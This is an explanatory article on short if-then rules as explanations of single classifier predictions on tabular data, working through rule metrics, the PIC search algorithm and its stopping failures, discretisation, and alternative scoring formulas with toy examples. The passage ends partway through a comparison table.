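# Short if-then rules as explanations of single predictions on tabular data

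## What a rule says about a single case

A rule explanation is a short if-then statement that accounts for one prediction about one row of a table. Suppose a bank keeps a table of past loans. Each row describes one borrower, with columns for features such as income, debt and age, and a last column for the class label, which records whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. Data in this layout are called tabular data. A classifier is any procedure that takes the feature values of a row and returns a class. When the classifier returns "default" or "repay" for a new applicant, the applicant will reasonably want to know why. One kind of answer is a rule such as "If income is low and debt is high, then default."

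Two other widely used methods, SHAP and LIME, explain a prediction by giving each feature a number for its part in it. A rule instead picks out a group of rows, using tests that anyone can check by hand, and assigns a class to the group. This makes it easy to read, but it provides information about the applicant only through the group, so how useful that information is depends on who else is in the group.

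The case is the row that somebody wants to classify or explain. A record is a row of the training data with its class label. A condition tests one feature ("debt is high"). A rule joins conditions with "and" and predicts one class. Its length is the number of conditions. A rule covers a row when the row meets all the conditions. The loan rule above has length 2 and covers every applicant with low income and high debt. It implies nothing about an applicant with low income and low debt, not even "repay".

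### Four numbers for one rule

*Personalized Interpretable Classification* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called the Personalized Interpretable Classifier (PIC), which runs a new search of the training records to find a rule for each case. The paper uses a toy table of seven records and four features. In the table, c1 and c2 are values of one feature and could stand for low and high debt, while a1, a2 and a3 are values of another and could stand for three age groups.

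| Row | f1 | f2 | f3 | f4 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record 1 | a1 | b1 | c1 | d1 | 1 |
| Record 2 | a1 | b2 | c1 | d2 | 1 |
| Record 3 | a2 | b3 | c2 | d1 | 1 |
| Record 4 | a1 | b2 | c2 | d1 | 2 |
| Record 5 | a2 | b3 | c1 | d2 | 2 |
| Record 6 | a3 | b1 | c2 | d1 | 2 |
| Record 7 | a1 | b2 | c2 | d2 | 2 |
| The case | a1 | b3 | c2 | d1 | unknown |

The rule "if c2 then class 2" covers the case and records 3, 4, 6 and 7. All of these records except record 3 belong to class 2. Four numbers describe the rule, and they differ only in what they count and what they divide by.

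| Quantity | Formula | "If c2 then class 2" | "If c2 then class 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | covered records of the rule's class ÷ covered records | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Recall | covered records of the rule's class ÷ all records of that class | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| Coverage | covered records ÷ all records | 4/7 | 4/7 |
| Support | covered records | 4 | 4 |

Precision and recall are equal for the first rule only because the rule covers four records and class 2 happens to have four members. Recall and coverage are easier to confuse, since both grow as a rule becomes more general. As the last column shows, swapping the class at the end of the rule changes recall but not coverage, because coverage doesn't depend on labels. The two can differ greatly when a class is rare. If 10 loans in 1,000 default and a rule predicting default covers exactly those 10, its recall is 100% and its coverage is 1%.

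Adding a condition to a rule never enlarges the group it covers, so coverage and support never rise. Recall doesn't rise either, as long as the class stays the same. Precision can rise or fall. Adding a1 to "if c2 then class 2" leaves records 4 and 7, both in class 2, and raises precision to 1. Adding d1 instead leaves records 3, 4 and 6, and precision drops to 2/3.

Papers use different names for these measures. Obregon (2026), in *RCProb*, which presents a method for reducing an ensemble of decision trees to a few rules, notes that precision is also called "rule accuracy" and, in association rule mining, "confidence". He and colleagues use "support" for the share of a class's records that meet the conditions, which is recall in the terms above. *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (2026) uses "coverage" for a count of rows, "coverage-rate" for the share, and "rule-width"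 for length. A reader comparing figures from two papers should check the formulas first.

A precision of 3/4 describes the group of records a rule covers, and the case belongs to many such groups at once, so we can't simply read it as a 75% chance that the case belongs to class 2. The rules "if a1 and c2 then class 2" and "if b3 and c2 then class 1" both cover the case with precision 1, but they predict opposite classes. We can't tell from precision alone which group to use. Support gives some help, since the first rule is based on two records and the second on one. *On the Trade-off Between Consistency and Coverage in Multi-label Rule Learning Heuristics* (2019) gives the usual reason for wanting more than precision, which is that rules that cover many rows tend to be more reliable even when they have more exceptions.

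A rule that covers only one or two records can easily reach a precision of 1 by luck, and a search through many candidate rules tends to pick out the lucky ones. Obregon calls this a form of the "winner's curse". The customary correction, due to Laplace, adds one imaginary record of each class to the covered group before dividing. With two classes, this lowers the precision of a one-record rule from 1 to 2/3 and that of a two-record rule from 1 to 3/4. Precision on the training records is exact for those records but only an estimate, usually too high, for other records. A more reliable check is to recompute it on labelled records not used in the search.

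### Predicting a label and describing a model

Every count so far has used true labels. That is the right standard for PIC, where the rule itself assigns the case's class and no other model is involved. Many other rules are post-hoc explanations, which describe the output of an existing model. In the bank's case, a complicated model has already returned "default", and the rule describes that output.

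In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) also distinguish models that are explainable by design from explanations produced afterwards. Their tool works on decision trees, which can be either the classifier itself or a surrogate, a simple model trained to imitate a complex one. Each path from the root of a tree to a leaf is a rule, and the leaf holds an estimated probability for the class it predicts. If the tree is the classifier, that probability is the confidence of the prediction. If the tree is a surrogate, it is the fidelity at the leaf, which is the estimated probability that the complex model returns the same class. The calculation is the same in both cases, except that the surrogate's class labels are the complex model's predictions.

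The precision of a post-hoc rule is the share of covered rows to which the model gives the rule's class. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) defines it this way for anchors, which are rules under which a model's output stays the same with at least a set probability. The rows counted are altered copies of the case rather than real records, and the model classifies each one. The calculation does not use true labels, so an anchor for a wrong prediction can have high precision.

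An invented model for the seven records shows how much the two measures can differ. The model uses only f4, and outputs class 1 for d1 and class 2 for d2. The case has d1, so the model puts it in class 1. Suppose the case later turns out to belong to class 2.

- "If c2 then class 2" is right about the case, and its precision on the true labels is 3/4. But the model outputs class 1 for records 3, 4 and 6 and class 2 only for record 7, so the rule's precision on the model's outputs is 1/4. It does not even end in the class that the model returned.
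- "If d1 then class 1" is wrong about the case, and its precision on the true labels is 1/2. On the model's outputs its precision and recall are both 1. It is a perfect description of a poor model.

An applicant rejected by this model and given the first rule as the reason would try to change f3, but doing so would not change the output.

Whether a rule should be judged against the model or against the data depends on who is asking. A rejected loan applicant needs to know about the bank's model, while a biologist mostly wants to know about the disease. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) examines the same choice for Shapley values, the feature scores behind SHAP. It compares a version that credits only the features a model uses with one that spreads credit over correlated features. On loan data, changing applicants' features in the order of their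 scores lowered the predicted risk of default much faster with the first version. On gene data from leukaemia patients, with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the second version found more of those 40 genes. These results are for feature scores, but the lesson carries over well enough to rules.

A post-hoc rule may match a model's outputs with high precision and still misdescribe how the model works. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most such models use age and criminal history but not race. Both features correlate with race in the data, so an explanation such as "this person is black, therefore arrest" could match the outputs fairly well even though the model does not use race. Rudin prefers to call such explanations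 "summaries of predictions", which seems a more accurate name for post-hoc rules. This objection does not apply to a rule that makes the prediction itself, since the rule is the whole computation. Even then, the rule explains only the prediction. That low income and high debt led a classifier to predict "default" does not show that they lead borrowers to default.

### Cutting numbers into intervals

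PIC's conditions test whether a feature equals a particular value, as in "f3 is c2". This works for features with few values but not for income, where a condition such as "income is 31,417" might cover one record, or none. Before the search starts, He and colleagues therefore divide every numeric feature into intervals (discretisation), so that a condition tests whether a value falls in a given interval. Rules from decision trees don't need this step, because their conditions have the form "income is at most t" and the algorithm that grows the tree chooses t.

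The simplest method, and the one PIC uses, is equal-width intervals. The user picks a number of intervals k, and each interval has width (maximum − minimum) ÷ k. Dougherty, Kohavi and Sahami list the method's weaknesses in *Supervised and Unsupervised Discretization of Continuous Features*, including that outliers stretch the range. If incomes run from 20,000 to 120,000, five intervals are each 20,000 wide. Adding one borrower with an income of 1,020,000 makes them 200,000 wide and puts everybody else in the lowest. "Income is in the lowest interval" then suggests a low income but is true of every borrower except one.

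The other weakness is that the method ignores class labels, so one interval can combine values that go with different classes. *Adaptive MSD-Splitting* (2026) points out that the method can also split a cluster of records that all share a class. Combining is worse for someone reading a single rule, because the rule doesn't show that it happened. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) divided the age column of Adult, a standard dataset from the 1994 US census, into three equal-width intervals, and the first contained everyone younger than 41.3. In a hypothetical sample, that interval holds 100 people under 25, of whom 90 have low earnings, and 100 people aged 35 to 41, of whom 50 do. The rule "if age is in the lowest interval, then low earnings" then has a precision of 140/200, or 0.7. A 23-year-old and a 40-year-old would both receive this rule with the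 same precision, although it is right for 90% of the younger group and 50% of the older group.

A check on overall accuracy may not catch the problem either. Patel trained a random forest (a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees) on the uncut data, then, without retraining it, gave it ages rounded to the middle of their interval. Across six ways of cutting ages into intervals, the predicted class changed for only 0.8% to 5.8% of the people tested. But for 45% to 94% of them, the class stayed the same while the SHAP score for age changed by more than repeat runs would explain. The experiment did not involve rules, so these percentages don't carry over to them, but it shows that explanations can change while predictions stay the same.

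Another option is equal-frequency intervals, which each hold about the same number of records and so cope with outliers. But in Patel's data the top third ran from age 44 to 90, which is hardly a natural group either. Supervised methods use the labels to place the cuts where the classes separate. Dougherty and colleagues tested one based on entropy, a measure of how mixed the classes are, on sixteen datasets. It improved the accuracy of naive Bayes, a simple classifier, on all but three. Even the cruder equal-width cuts raised the classifier's average accuracy.

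The user also has to choose k. More intervals lose less information but can overfit a small dataset, as *On the Effectiveness of Discretizing Quantitative Attributes in Linear Classifiers* (2017) notes. For rules, this happens because narrower intervals reduce the support of each rule. He and colleagues used ten intervals on Adult and on a German credit dataset, five on their other public datasets with numeric features, and three on a breast cancer dataset with 1,522 numeric features and 551 training records. If values were spread evenly and independently over the intervals, a rule of length 2 on the cancer data would cover about 61 records with three intervals and five or six with ten.

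## Searching the training data for one case's rule

Given a table of labelled records and one case whose class is unknown, PIC searches for the best rule that covers the case. The rule's class becomes the prediction, and its conditions become the explanation. PIC is a lazy learning method because it starts searching only when it is given the case.

He and colleagues want a rule to be short and to have a high weighted score, A = α × precision + (1 − α) × recall. The user chooses α between 0 and 1, and both precision and recall use the records' true labels. A longer rule may score higher, so these two aims don't determine which rule is best, and the choice depends on the details of the search procedure.

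PIC's conditions test for exact values, so every condition in a rule that covers the case must use the case's own value. For the case (a1, b3, c2, d1) in the seven-record table, a condition on f3 has to be c2. Each feature is then either in the rule or out of it, so M features give 2^M sets of conditions. The four features here give 16 sets, compared with 144 if conditions could use any value in the table.

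One of the 16 is the empty set, which PIC excludes. Its rule, "Class 2, whatever the features", covers all seven records with precision 4/7 and recall 1. At α = 0.5 it would score 0.786, more than any other rule, even though it explains nothing about the case.

The other 15 sets are easy to check by hand, but the number of sets doubles with each extra feature. The German credit data have 20 features and about a million sets. The breast cancer data have 1,522 features and 2^1522 sets, a number with 459 digits.

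### One length at a time

PIC avoids most of these sets by working from short rules to long ones:

1. Score every one-condition rule under every class, and keep the best.
2. Do the same for every two-condition rule.
3. If the best two-condition rule doesn't score strictly higher than the best one-condition rule, stop and return the one-condition rule.
4. Otherwise go on to three conditions, and so on, up to a maximum length that the user sets.

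The table below gives the scores for the seven records at α = 0.5. Each row shows the class with the higher score.

| Conditions | Class 1 records covered | Class 2 records covered | Class chosen | Precision | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.583 |
| b3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.417 |
| c2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.750 |
| d1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.583 |
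| a1 and b3 | 0 | 0 | none | – | – | – |
| a1 and c2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.750 |
| a1 and d1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.417 |
| b3 and c2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.667 |
| b3 and d1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.667 |
| c2 and d1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.583 |

The condition a1 covers two records of each class, so its precision is 1/2 whichever class it predicts. Class 1 is chosen because its recall is higher: a1 covers two of its three records, but only two of the other class's four.

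The best one-condition rule is "if c2 then class 2", with a score of 0.75. Adding a1 gives the best two-condition rule, which raises precision from 3/4 to 1 but lowers recall from 3/4 to 1/2, so at α = 0.5 the score is still 0.75. Because the score hasn't improved, the search stops, returns "if c2 then class 2" and puts the case in class 2. Continuing wouldn't have found a better rule, since the best three-condition rule scores 0.667 and no record meets all four conditions.

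PIC does not include length in the score, so a rule with five conditions and a rule with one get the same A if their precision and recall are the same, and an improvement of 0.001 is enough to justify another condition. Length affects the result only through the search, which runs from short rules to long ones, stops at the first length that brings no improvement, and gives ties to the shorter rule. The returned rule therefore scores higher than every shorter rule that covers the case, so dropping any of its conditions would lower the score. However, a longer rule may still score higher.

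### Skipping rules that cannot win

Even with early stopping, scoring every rule of a given length can take a long time. PIC avoids some of this work by using an upper bound on the score of rules it hasn't tried.

For a fixed class, adding a condition never raises a rule's recall, and precision can't go above 1. So no extension of a rule can score more than α + (1 − α) × recall, as long as the class stays the same. The class may change, however: c2 alone goes with class 2, while "b3 and c2" goes with class 1. PIC therefore works out the recall under every class and uses the highest:

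bound = α + (1 − α) × (highest recall under any class)

The condition b3 covers one of the three records in class 1 and one of the four in class 2. Its highest recall is 1/3, so at α = 0.5 its bound is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.667. The search has already found a rule that scores 0.75, so no rule containing b3 can be the best. This removes seven of the 11 sets with two or more conditions. The bound could not be lower here, because "b3 and c2" and "b3 and d1" both score exactly 0.667.

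PIC prunes at three points for each length:

- **When it builds candidates.** PIC forms a longer set only if every set obtained by removing one condition has survived. With b3 gone, three pairs are left: "a1 and c2", "a1 and d1", and "c2 and d1".
- **Before it counts records.** PIC already knows the recall of the shorter rules inside each candidate. Under each class it takes the lowest of these, since the candidate's recall can't exceed any of them. It puts the highest of the resulting figures into the bound, and discards the candidate if the bound does not exceed the best score so far.
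- **After it counts records.** The candidate now has a recall of its own under each class. If the bound based on this recall does not exceed the best score so far, PIC builds no longer rules from the candidate.

The second of these checks removes two of the three remaining pairs. For "a1 and c2", the lowest recall is 1/3 under class 1 and 1/2 under class 2, so the bound is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.75. That only equals the best score, so PIC drops the pair without reading the records. It drops "c2 and d1" for the same reason. PIC then scores "a1 and d1", which has a bound of 0.833, and gets 0.417. In all, PIC scores five of the 15 sets. In their walk-through, He et al. print a bound of 0.833 for all three pairs and so score all three. Their formula gives 0.75 for two of them, but the answer is the same with either bound.

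Pruning discards only rules that can't beat the best score so far, so the pruned search ends with the same score as the full search, and any loss in score comes from the stopping criterion.

### Where the search stops too soon

The stopping rule assumes that if the best rule of one length is no better than the best rule of the previous length, longer rules won't be better either. This is false for some tables, and the standard counterexample is parity. Take three features that are each 0 or 1, and let the class be "odd" when the number of 1s is odd and "even" otherwise. Suppose all eight combinations are equally common and the case has three 1s. At α = 0.7 the scores are as follows.

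| Length | Precision | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.425 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.775 |

Knowing one or two features doesn't help predict the class. Adding a second condition halves the covered group, so recall falls and precision stays the same. The score drops from 0.5 to 0.425, so PIC stops and returns a one-condition rule that is right half the time. The class it predicts is arbitrary, because "odd" and "even" tie. The three-condition rule would have been right every time. Changing α doesn't help, because a second condition doesn't raise the score at any value of α. More records of the same kind wouldn't help either.

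PIC does better here than many greedy methods (methods that take the best-looking next step and never go back). Most of them fail on parity with only two features. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) explains why for decision trees. Splitting on either informative feature leaves the classes evenly mixed, so the algorithm may split on an irrelevant feature instead. PIC scores every pair of conditions that survives pruning, rather than building pairs from the best single condition. With two-feature parity, the right pair has precision 1 and recall 1/2, for a score of 0.85 at α = 0.7. PIC can therefore find a rule whose first condition is useless on its own, but not one whose first two conditions are useless until a third is added.

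Few real tables look like parity, but PIC's search can also fail on monotone problems, in which raising a feature can push the class in only one direction. Loan risk is roughly monotone, since more debt rarely makes a borrower safer. *Top-down induction of decision trees* (2019) points out that considering only monotone functions excludes parity-like examples.

Suppose the records have three yes-or-no features: low income, high debt and no savings. All eight combinations are equally common, and borrowers default only when all three are true. The case is an applicant with all three. A candidate rule's figures depend only on how many of these conditions it uses. At α = 0.7, the candidates score as follows.

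| Rule | Precision | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| If low income, then repay | 3/4 | 3/7 | 0.654 |
| If low income, then default | 1/4 | 1 | 0.475 |
| If low income and high debt, then default | 1/2 | 1 | 0.650 |
| If low income and high debt, then repay | 1/2 | 1/7 | 0.393 |
| If low income, high debt and no savings, then default | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |

The best two-condition rule scores slightly lower than the best one-condition rule, so the search stops. The next step would have reached a perfect rule for default. Instead, PIC predicts that the applicant will repay, and gives low income (or one of the other two warning signs) as the reason. He and colleagues found that PIC performs best when α is between 0.7 and 0.9. The gap between the two scores is small at α = 0.7, but at α = 0.9 the best one-condition rule scores 0.718 and the best two-condition rule 0.550.

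The search goes wrong in this example because it compares the classes at every length. Seven in eight borrowers repay, so almost any single condition looks fairly precise when paired with "repay". The score for default rises with length, from 0.475 to 0.650 to 1, but at length 2 it is still below the score for repay. Searching separately for each class and comparing the best rules at the end would fix this example, but not the parity one. He and colleagues suggest that class imbalance probably explains PIC's weak results on three of their datasets, and early stopping may be part of how imbalance causes them.

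It is harder to judge how much this matters in practice. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026) notes that where researchers can compute the best possible model, greedy methods often find it or come close. But the evidence it cites concerns decision trees for a whole dataset, where later splits can make up for a poor early one. PIC has a single rule for each case, so no later rule can correct a poor choice.

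### Letting the bound decide when to stop

PIC already calculates the bounds it would need to avoid both failures. In the parity example, each single condition has a bound of 0.7 + 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.85 and the best score is 0.5, so the search stops while the bounds still allow a much better rule. In the loan example, the bound is 1. If the search continued until no remaining bound exceeded the best score found, it would always return a rule with the highest score, and it would find the three-condition rule in both examples.

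Webb's *OPUS* describes a search for the best conjunctive rule for a chosen class. Its bound is much like PIC's and is based on the best possible result of adding conditions to a rule, which is to keep all the covered records of that class and lose the others. The search tries the candidates with the highest bounds first and continues until no remaining bound beats the best rule found. When it can rule out a condition at some point, it removes that condition from every branch below, which roughly halves the remaining search space.

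Webb ran this search on fourteen datasets, once for each class. The score was the Laplace-corrected precision, and the conditions had the form "feature is not this value". An audiology dataset had 162 possible conditions, and so 2^162 sets, but the search examined only 7,044 candidates across all 24 classes. It examined 391 for a mushroom dataset with 126 conditions, but 447,786 for a breast cancer dataset with only 91, so the number of possible rules is a poor predictor of how many the search will examine. In the worst case the bound removes nothing and the search has to examine every set.

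However, an exact search does not guarantee better predictions. Webb recounts an earlier comparison in which classifiers built from the highest-scoring rules were generally less accurate than classifiers built by a heuristic search that looked for those rules but did not find them. Quinlan and Cameron-Jones developed a theory of this effect, which they called oversearching and which is closely related to the winner's curse.

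More recent evidence favours exact search. *Better Short than Greedy* (Boley, Teshuva and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches within boosting, a method that adds rules one at a time so that each corrects the errors of those before it. With up to ten rules, exact search gave better average results than greedy search on all 24 datasets. The difference was practically zero on five of them and exceeded 0.03 on only four, on scales where a perfect model scores 1. In tic-tac-toe, both methods began with a rule about the centre square. Exact search then added rules about lines of three, while greedy search first added a largely useless rule about two squares. Computing times were within a factor of five on 13 datasets, but exact search took more than 50 times as long on three.

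PIC resembles Webb's setting more than Boley's. Boley and colleagues argue that boosting guards against overfitting in a more principled way than a limited search does, and their formula also shrinks the weight of rules that cover few records. PIC picks a single rule by its raw score, and only the recall term protects it against small groups that score well by chance. An exact version of PIC would certainly find rules with higher scores. It is an open question whether those rules would predict better, and this may well depend on α.

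Boley and colleagues also describe a compromise in which a search with bounds can stop at any time and report how far its rule might be from the best. It does this by dividing the rule's score by the highest remaining bound. In the parity example, PIC would report 0.5 ÷ 0.85, or 0.59. This guarantees only that the rule's score is at least 59% of the best possible, which is a good reason to keep searching.

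### The cost of searching again for every case

The number of candidate rules grows quickly with rule length. The 1,522 features of the breast cancer data give 1,522 single conditions, 1,157,481 pairs and about 586 million triples. Without pruning, scoring every pair against the 551 training records takes about 638 million checks for one case, and PIC has to repeat them for each new case.

He and colleagues set the maximum length to 2 on these data so that the experiment would finish within a day. Classifying 30 cases took 64,188 seconds at α = 0.7 and 84,999 seconds at α = 0.9, or about 36 and 47 minutes per case. At the α = 0.7 speed, checking all the triples would take more than twelve days per case unless pruning removed most of them. Every rule PIC returned had exactly two conditions, so the search ended because it reached the cap, not because it met the stopping rule. He and colleagues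 acknowledge that PIC might have found better rules with a higher cap.

The bound probably explains the difference in time between the two runs. It is α plus a non-negative term, so it never falls below α, and PIC can't prune anything until it has found a rule that scores at least α. PIC finds one early in the seven-record example, where α is 0.5 and the first good rule scores 0.75. At α = 0.9, it can't start pruning until it finds a rule with almost no exceptions.

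The search can take a lot of computation even when there are few features. Adult has 13, which give 91 sets of one or two conditions, but He and colleagues capped the length at 2 there as well. The dataset has 30,162 rows, and a fifth of them were held out for testing at a time, so PIC ran about 6,000 searches through some 24,000 records in each round. By contrast, a method that learns one model for all cases reads the training data once and then classifies each new case almost immediately.

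In March 2025, He and colleagues revised their paper to add fPIC, an approximate algorithm meant to run faster than PIC. Because it is approximate, it may return a different rule from PIC for the same case.

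## Combining precision and recall into one score

PIC needs a single number to rank its candidate rules, because one rule may have better precision and another better recall. The weighted score A is one such number. Other formulas can lead to a longer or shorter rule for the same case, and sometimes to the opposite class.

### Why one measure is not enough

A search for the highest precision tends to end at a rule that covers one record. Fürnkranz and Flach (2005) point out in *ROC ’n’ Rule Learning* that a search can keep adding conditions until only one record of the right class is left, which gives a precision of 1. This is the maximum, so a rule that covers 500 records without an exception can only tie with it.

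Rules often tie on precision. In one comparison in *Optimal Pattern Detection Tree for Symbolic Rule-Based Classification* (2026), five rule learners all reached a precision of 1 on the training records, but their coverage ranged from 11% to 25%.

Recall has the opposite fault, because it does not penalize exceptions. When all applicants are over 18, the rule "If the applicant is over 18, then default" covers every borrower who defaulted, so its recall is 1. The rule "If the applicant is over 18, then repay" also has a recall of 1. A condition that everybody meets has a recall of 1 for every class but provides no information about any of them.

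### What α controls

A new condition usually raises precision and lowers recall. The score changes by α × (gain in precision) − (1 − α) × (loss in recall), so the condition pays only if

α × (gain in precision) > (1 − α) × (loss in recall).

One point of precision therefore counts as much as α ÷ (1 − α) points of recall, which is one point at α = 0.5, 2.3 points at α = 0.7 and nine points at α = 0.9. At α = 0.9, adding a condition that raises precision by five points improves the score even if it lowers recall by 44 points.

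In the seven-record example, adding a1 to "if c2 then class 2" raises precision by 1/4 and lowers recall by 1/4. The added condition therefore raises the combined score when α is above 0.5, and the two rules tie when α is exactly 0.5.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | A at α = 0.5 | A at α = 0.7 | A at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If c2, then class 2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| If a1 and c2, then class 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.750 | 0.850 | 0.950 |
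| If b3 and c2, then class 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.933 |

At α = 0.9, PIC returns "if a1 and c2 then class 2" with a score of 0.95. No three-condition rule scores above 0.933. The prediction is the same as at α = 0.5, but a rule for the opposite class now scores only 0.017 lower. Both rules have precision 1, so the gap comes entirely from recall and equals (1 − α) × 1/6, which shrinks towards zero as α approaches 1.

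The winning rule covers two records and the competing rule covers one. If either record 4 or record 7 were missing from the table, the two rules would tie. Somebody who sees only the winning rule and its score of 0.95 cannot know this. PIC already scores candidates under every class, so it could show the best rule it found for each class side by side.

On real data, the user's choice of α has a large effect on how specific the rules are, and therefore on how personal the explanations are. He and colleagues report that on the German credit data, where rules were capped at four conditions, the average rule had 1.39 conditions at α = 0.7 and 3.77 at α = 0.9. The average number of different rules rose from 4.8 to 111.6. For the 30 breast cancer patients, PIC used two different rules at α = 0.7 and 26 at α = 0.9, with the same accuracy.

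### Four other formulas

In the formulas below, p is the number of covered records in the rule's class, and n is the number of covered records in other classes. The class share s is the fraction of all records that belong to the rule's class, which is 4/7 for class 2 and 3/7 for class 1.

| Score | Formula | c2 → class 2 | a1 and c2 → class 2 | b3 and c2 → class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, α = 0.9 | α × precision + (1 − α) × recall | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
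| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Laplace estimate | (p + 1) ÷ (p + n + 2) | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| m-estimate, m = 2 | (p + m × s) ÷ (p + n + m) | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Weighted relative accuracy | coverage × (precision − s) | 0.102 | 0.122 | 0.082 |

The short rule scores higher on F1, while "a1 and c2" scores higher on the other measures. The one-record rule for class 1 scores clearly higher than "if c2 then class 2" only on A.

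**F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either of them is low. The score A is an ordinary weighted average of the two, so high precision can make up for recall near zero. F1 also has a weighted version with a parameter β, where β = 0.5 gives precision a weight of 0.8 and recall a weight of 0.2 in the harmonic mean.

**The Laplace estimate**, the correction for small support introduced earlier, does not account for recall. It gives the same score, 2/3, to a rule that is correct for three of the four records it covers and a rule that is correct for the only record it covers.

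**The m-estimate** adds m imaginary records, divided among the classes in proportion to their frequency. With two equally common classes and m = 2, it is the same as Laplace. *Efficient learning of large sets of locally optimal classification rules* (Huynh, Fürnkranz and Beck, 2023) includes an eight-record example whose scores match the m-estimate with m = 1. A rule that covers one record with no exceptions scores 0.69, and one that covers three with no exceptions scores 0.84.

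**Weighted relative accuracy** is a rule's precision minus the predicted class's share of the data, multiplied by the rule's coverage. A rule whose condition is unrelated to the class scores zero. *Fuzzy Implicative Rules* (2025) lists weighted relative accuracy as a measure of interest, rather than of generality (such as coverage) or precision.

Rules whose precision is below the class share get negative scores. Multiplying by a small coverage brings these scores closer to zero, so a bad rule scores higher the fewer records it covers. *Approximating Parameter Regions for Multistationarity and Multistability in Mass-Action Systems* (2026), which searches for rules about models of chemical reactions, includes a variant that divides by coverage for such rules. The paper also warns that a positive score is not a test of statistical significance. The one-record rule for class 1 scores 0.082,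 yet a record picked at random has a 3/7 chance of belonging to that class.

Fürnkranz and Flach plot each rule as a point, with n on the horizontal axis and p on the vertical, to show how several of these formulas are related. Rules with equal precision lie on a straight line through the origin. The m-estimate moves the point where these lines meet away from the origin, so the lines become closer to parallel as m grows. At m = 0 it ranks rules exactly as precision does, and for very large m it ranks them as weighted relative accuracy does. F1 moves the meeting point to the left along the horizontal axis.

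Near the origin of their plot, where rules cover few records, recall is almost zero, so A is little more than α × precision. A therefore has the same weakness as precision where precision is least reliable.

### How the formulas treat a lucky record

Suppose a table has 1,000 records, half of them in the class of interest. One rule covers a single record of that class. Another covers 250 records, of which 200 belong to the class.

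| Score | 1 record, no exceptions | 250 records, 50 exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| A, α = 0.7 | 0.701 | 0.680 |
| A, α = 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.760 |
| F1 | 0.004 | 0.533 |
| Laplace estimate | 0.667 | 0.798 |
| m-estimate, m = 22.5 | 0.521 | 0.775 |
| Weighted relative accuracy | 0.0005 | 0.075 |

Only A scores the one-record rule higher, at both ends of the range where PIC performs best. In a large class, a one-record rule scores slightly more than α. A rule with full recall can beat that only if its precision is above roughly 2 − 1/α, which is 0.57 at α = 0.7 and 0.89 at α = 0.9. At α = 0.9, a rule that covers the entire class with a precision of 0.88 would therefore lose to a one-record rule.

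PIC often stops before it reaches rules this narrow, because of its stopping criterion or the limit on rule length. An exact search using the same score would lack this protection against rules that score well by chance.

A simple fix is to keep A but replace precision with the Laplace estimate. At α = 0.9, the one-record rule above then scores 0.60 and the broader rule 0.76. In the seven-record example, "a1 and c2" scores 0.725 and the rule for class 1 scores 0.633, so the gap between the two classes grows from 0.017 to 0.092. The change would also help with pruning, because if a rule covers p records of a class, no extension of it can have a Laplace estimate above (p + 1) ÷ (p + 2) for that class, which is a tighter limit than 1.

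Correcting the estimates after the search gives a more realistic figure for the chosen rule, but the search may already have chosen a rule that scored well by chance. Obregon's method corrects the estimates while it is still combining and simplifying the rules of a tree ensemble. Across 23 datasets, it produced about 39% fewer rules than its predecessor, which used raw proportions. It typically reduced log-loss, which penalizes confident wrong probabilities most heavily, by 72% for random forests and 63% for gradient boosting. Obregon detected no difference in how well the rules predicted the class. The experiment also changed other parts of the estimate, so the gains are not due to a Laplace-style correction alone.

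Another option is to reject every rule whose support is below a minimum. Fürnkranz and Flach think this crude filter may be quite suitable for avoiding overfitting. They are more doubtful about significance tests, which check whether the covered records differ from a random sample and don't necessarily exclude small groups. But the minimum is hard to set. Huynh and colleagues note that a high minimum may exclude the best rule for some records, while a low one can leave an exhaustive search with too many rules to check.

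A score can also penalize rules for small groups too heavily. Suppose half of all patients have a disease, and the disease has ten equally common subtypes, each with its own clear sign. A rule for one subtype could have precision 1, but its recall would be only 0.1 and its F1 0.18. A rule whose condition every patient meets would be useless, yet it would have precision 0.5, recall 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The subtype rule would score higher on A, by 0.73 to 0.65 at α = 0.7. Breast cancer has many molecular subtypes, which is one reason He and colleagues give for wanting a separate rule for each patient.

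### The pull of the largest class

Suppose that 1,350 of 1,800 borrowers repaid and 450 defaulted. An applicant meets the conditions of two rules:

- The first predicts "repay". It covers 1,620 borrowers, of whom 1,215 repaid, so its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.9.
- The second predicts "default". It covers 100 borrowers, of whom 90 defaulted, so its precision is 0.9 and its recall is 0.2.

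| Score | Rule for "repay" | Rule for "default" |
|---|---|---|
| A, α = 0.7 | 0.795 | 0.690 |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| Laplace estimate | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| m-estimate, m = 22.5 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Weighted relative accuracy | 0 | 0.036 |

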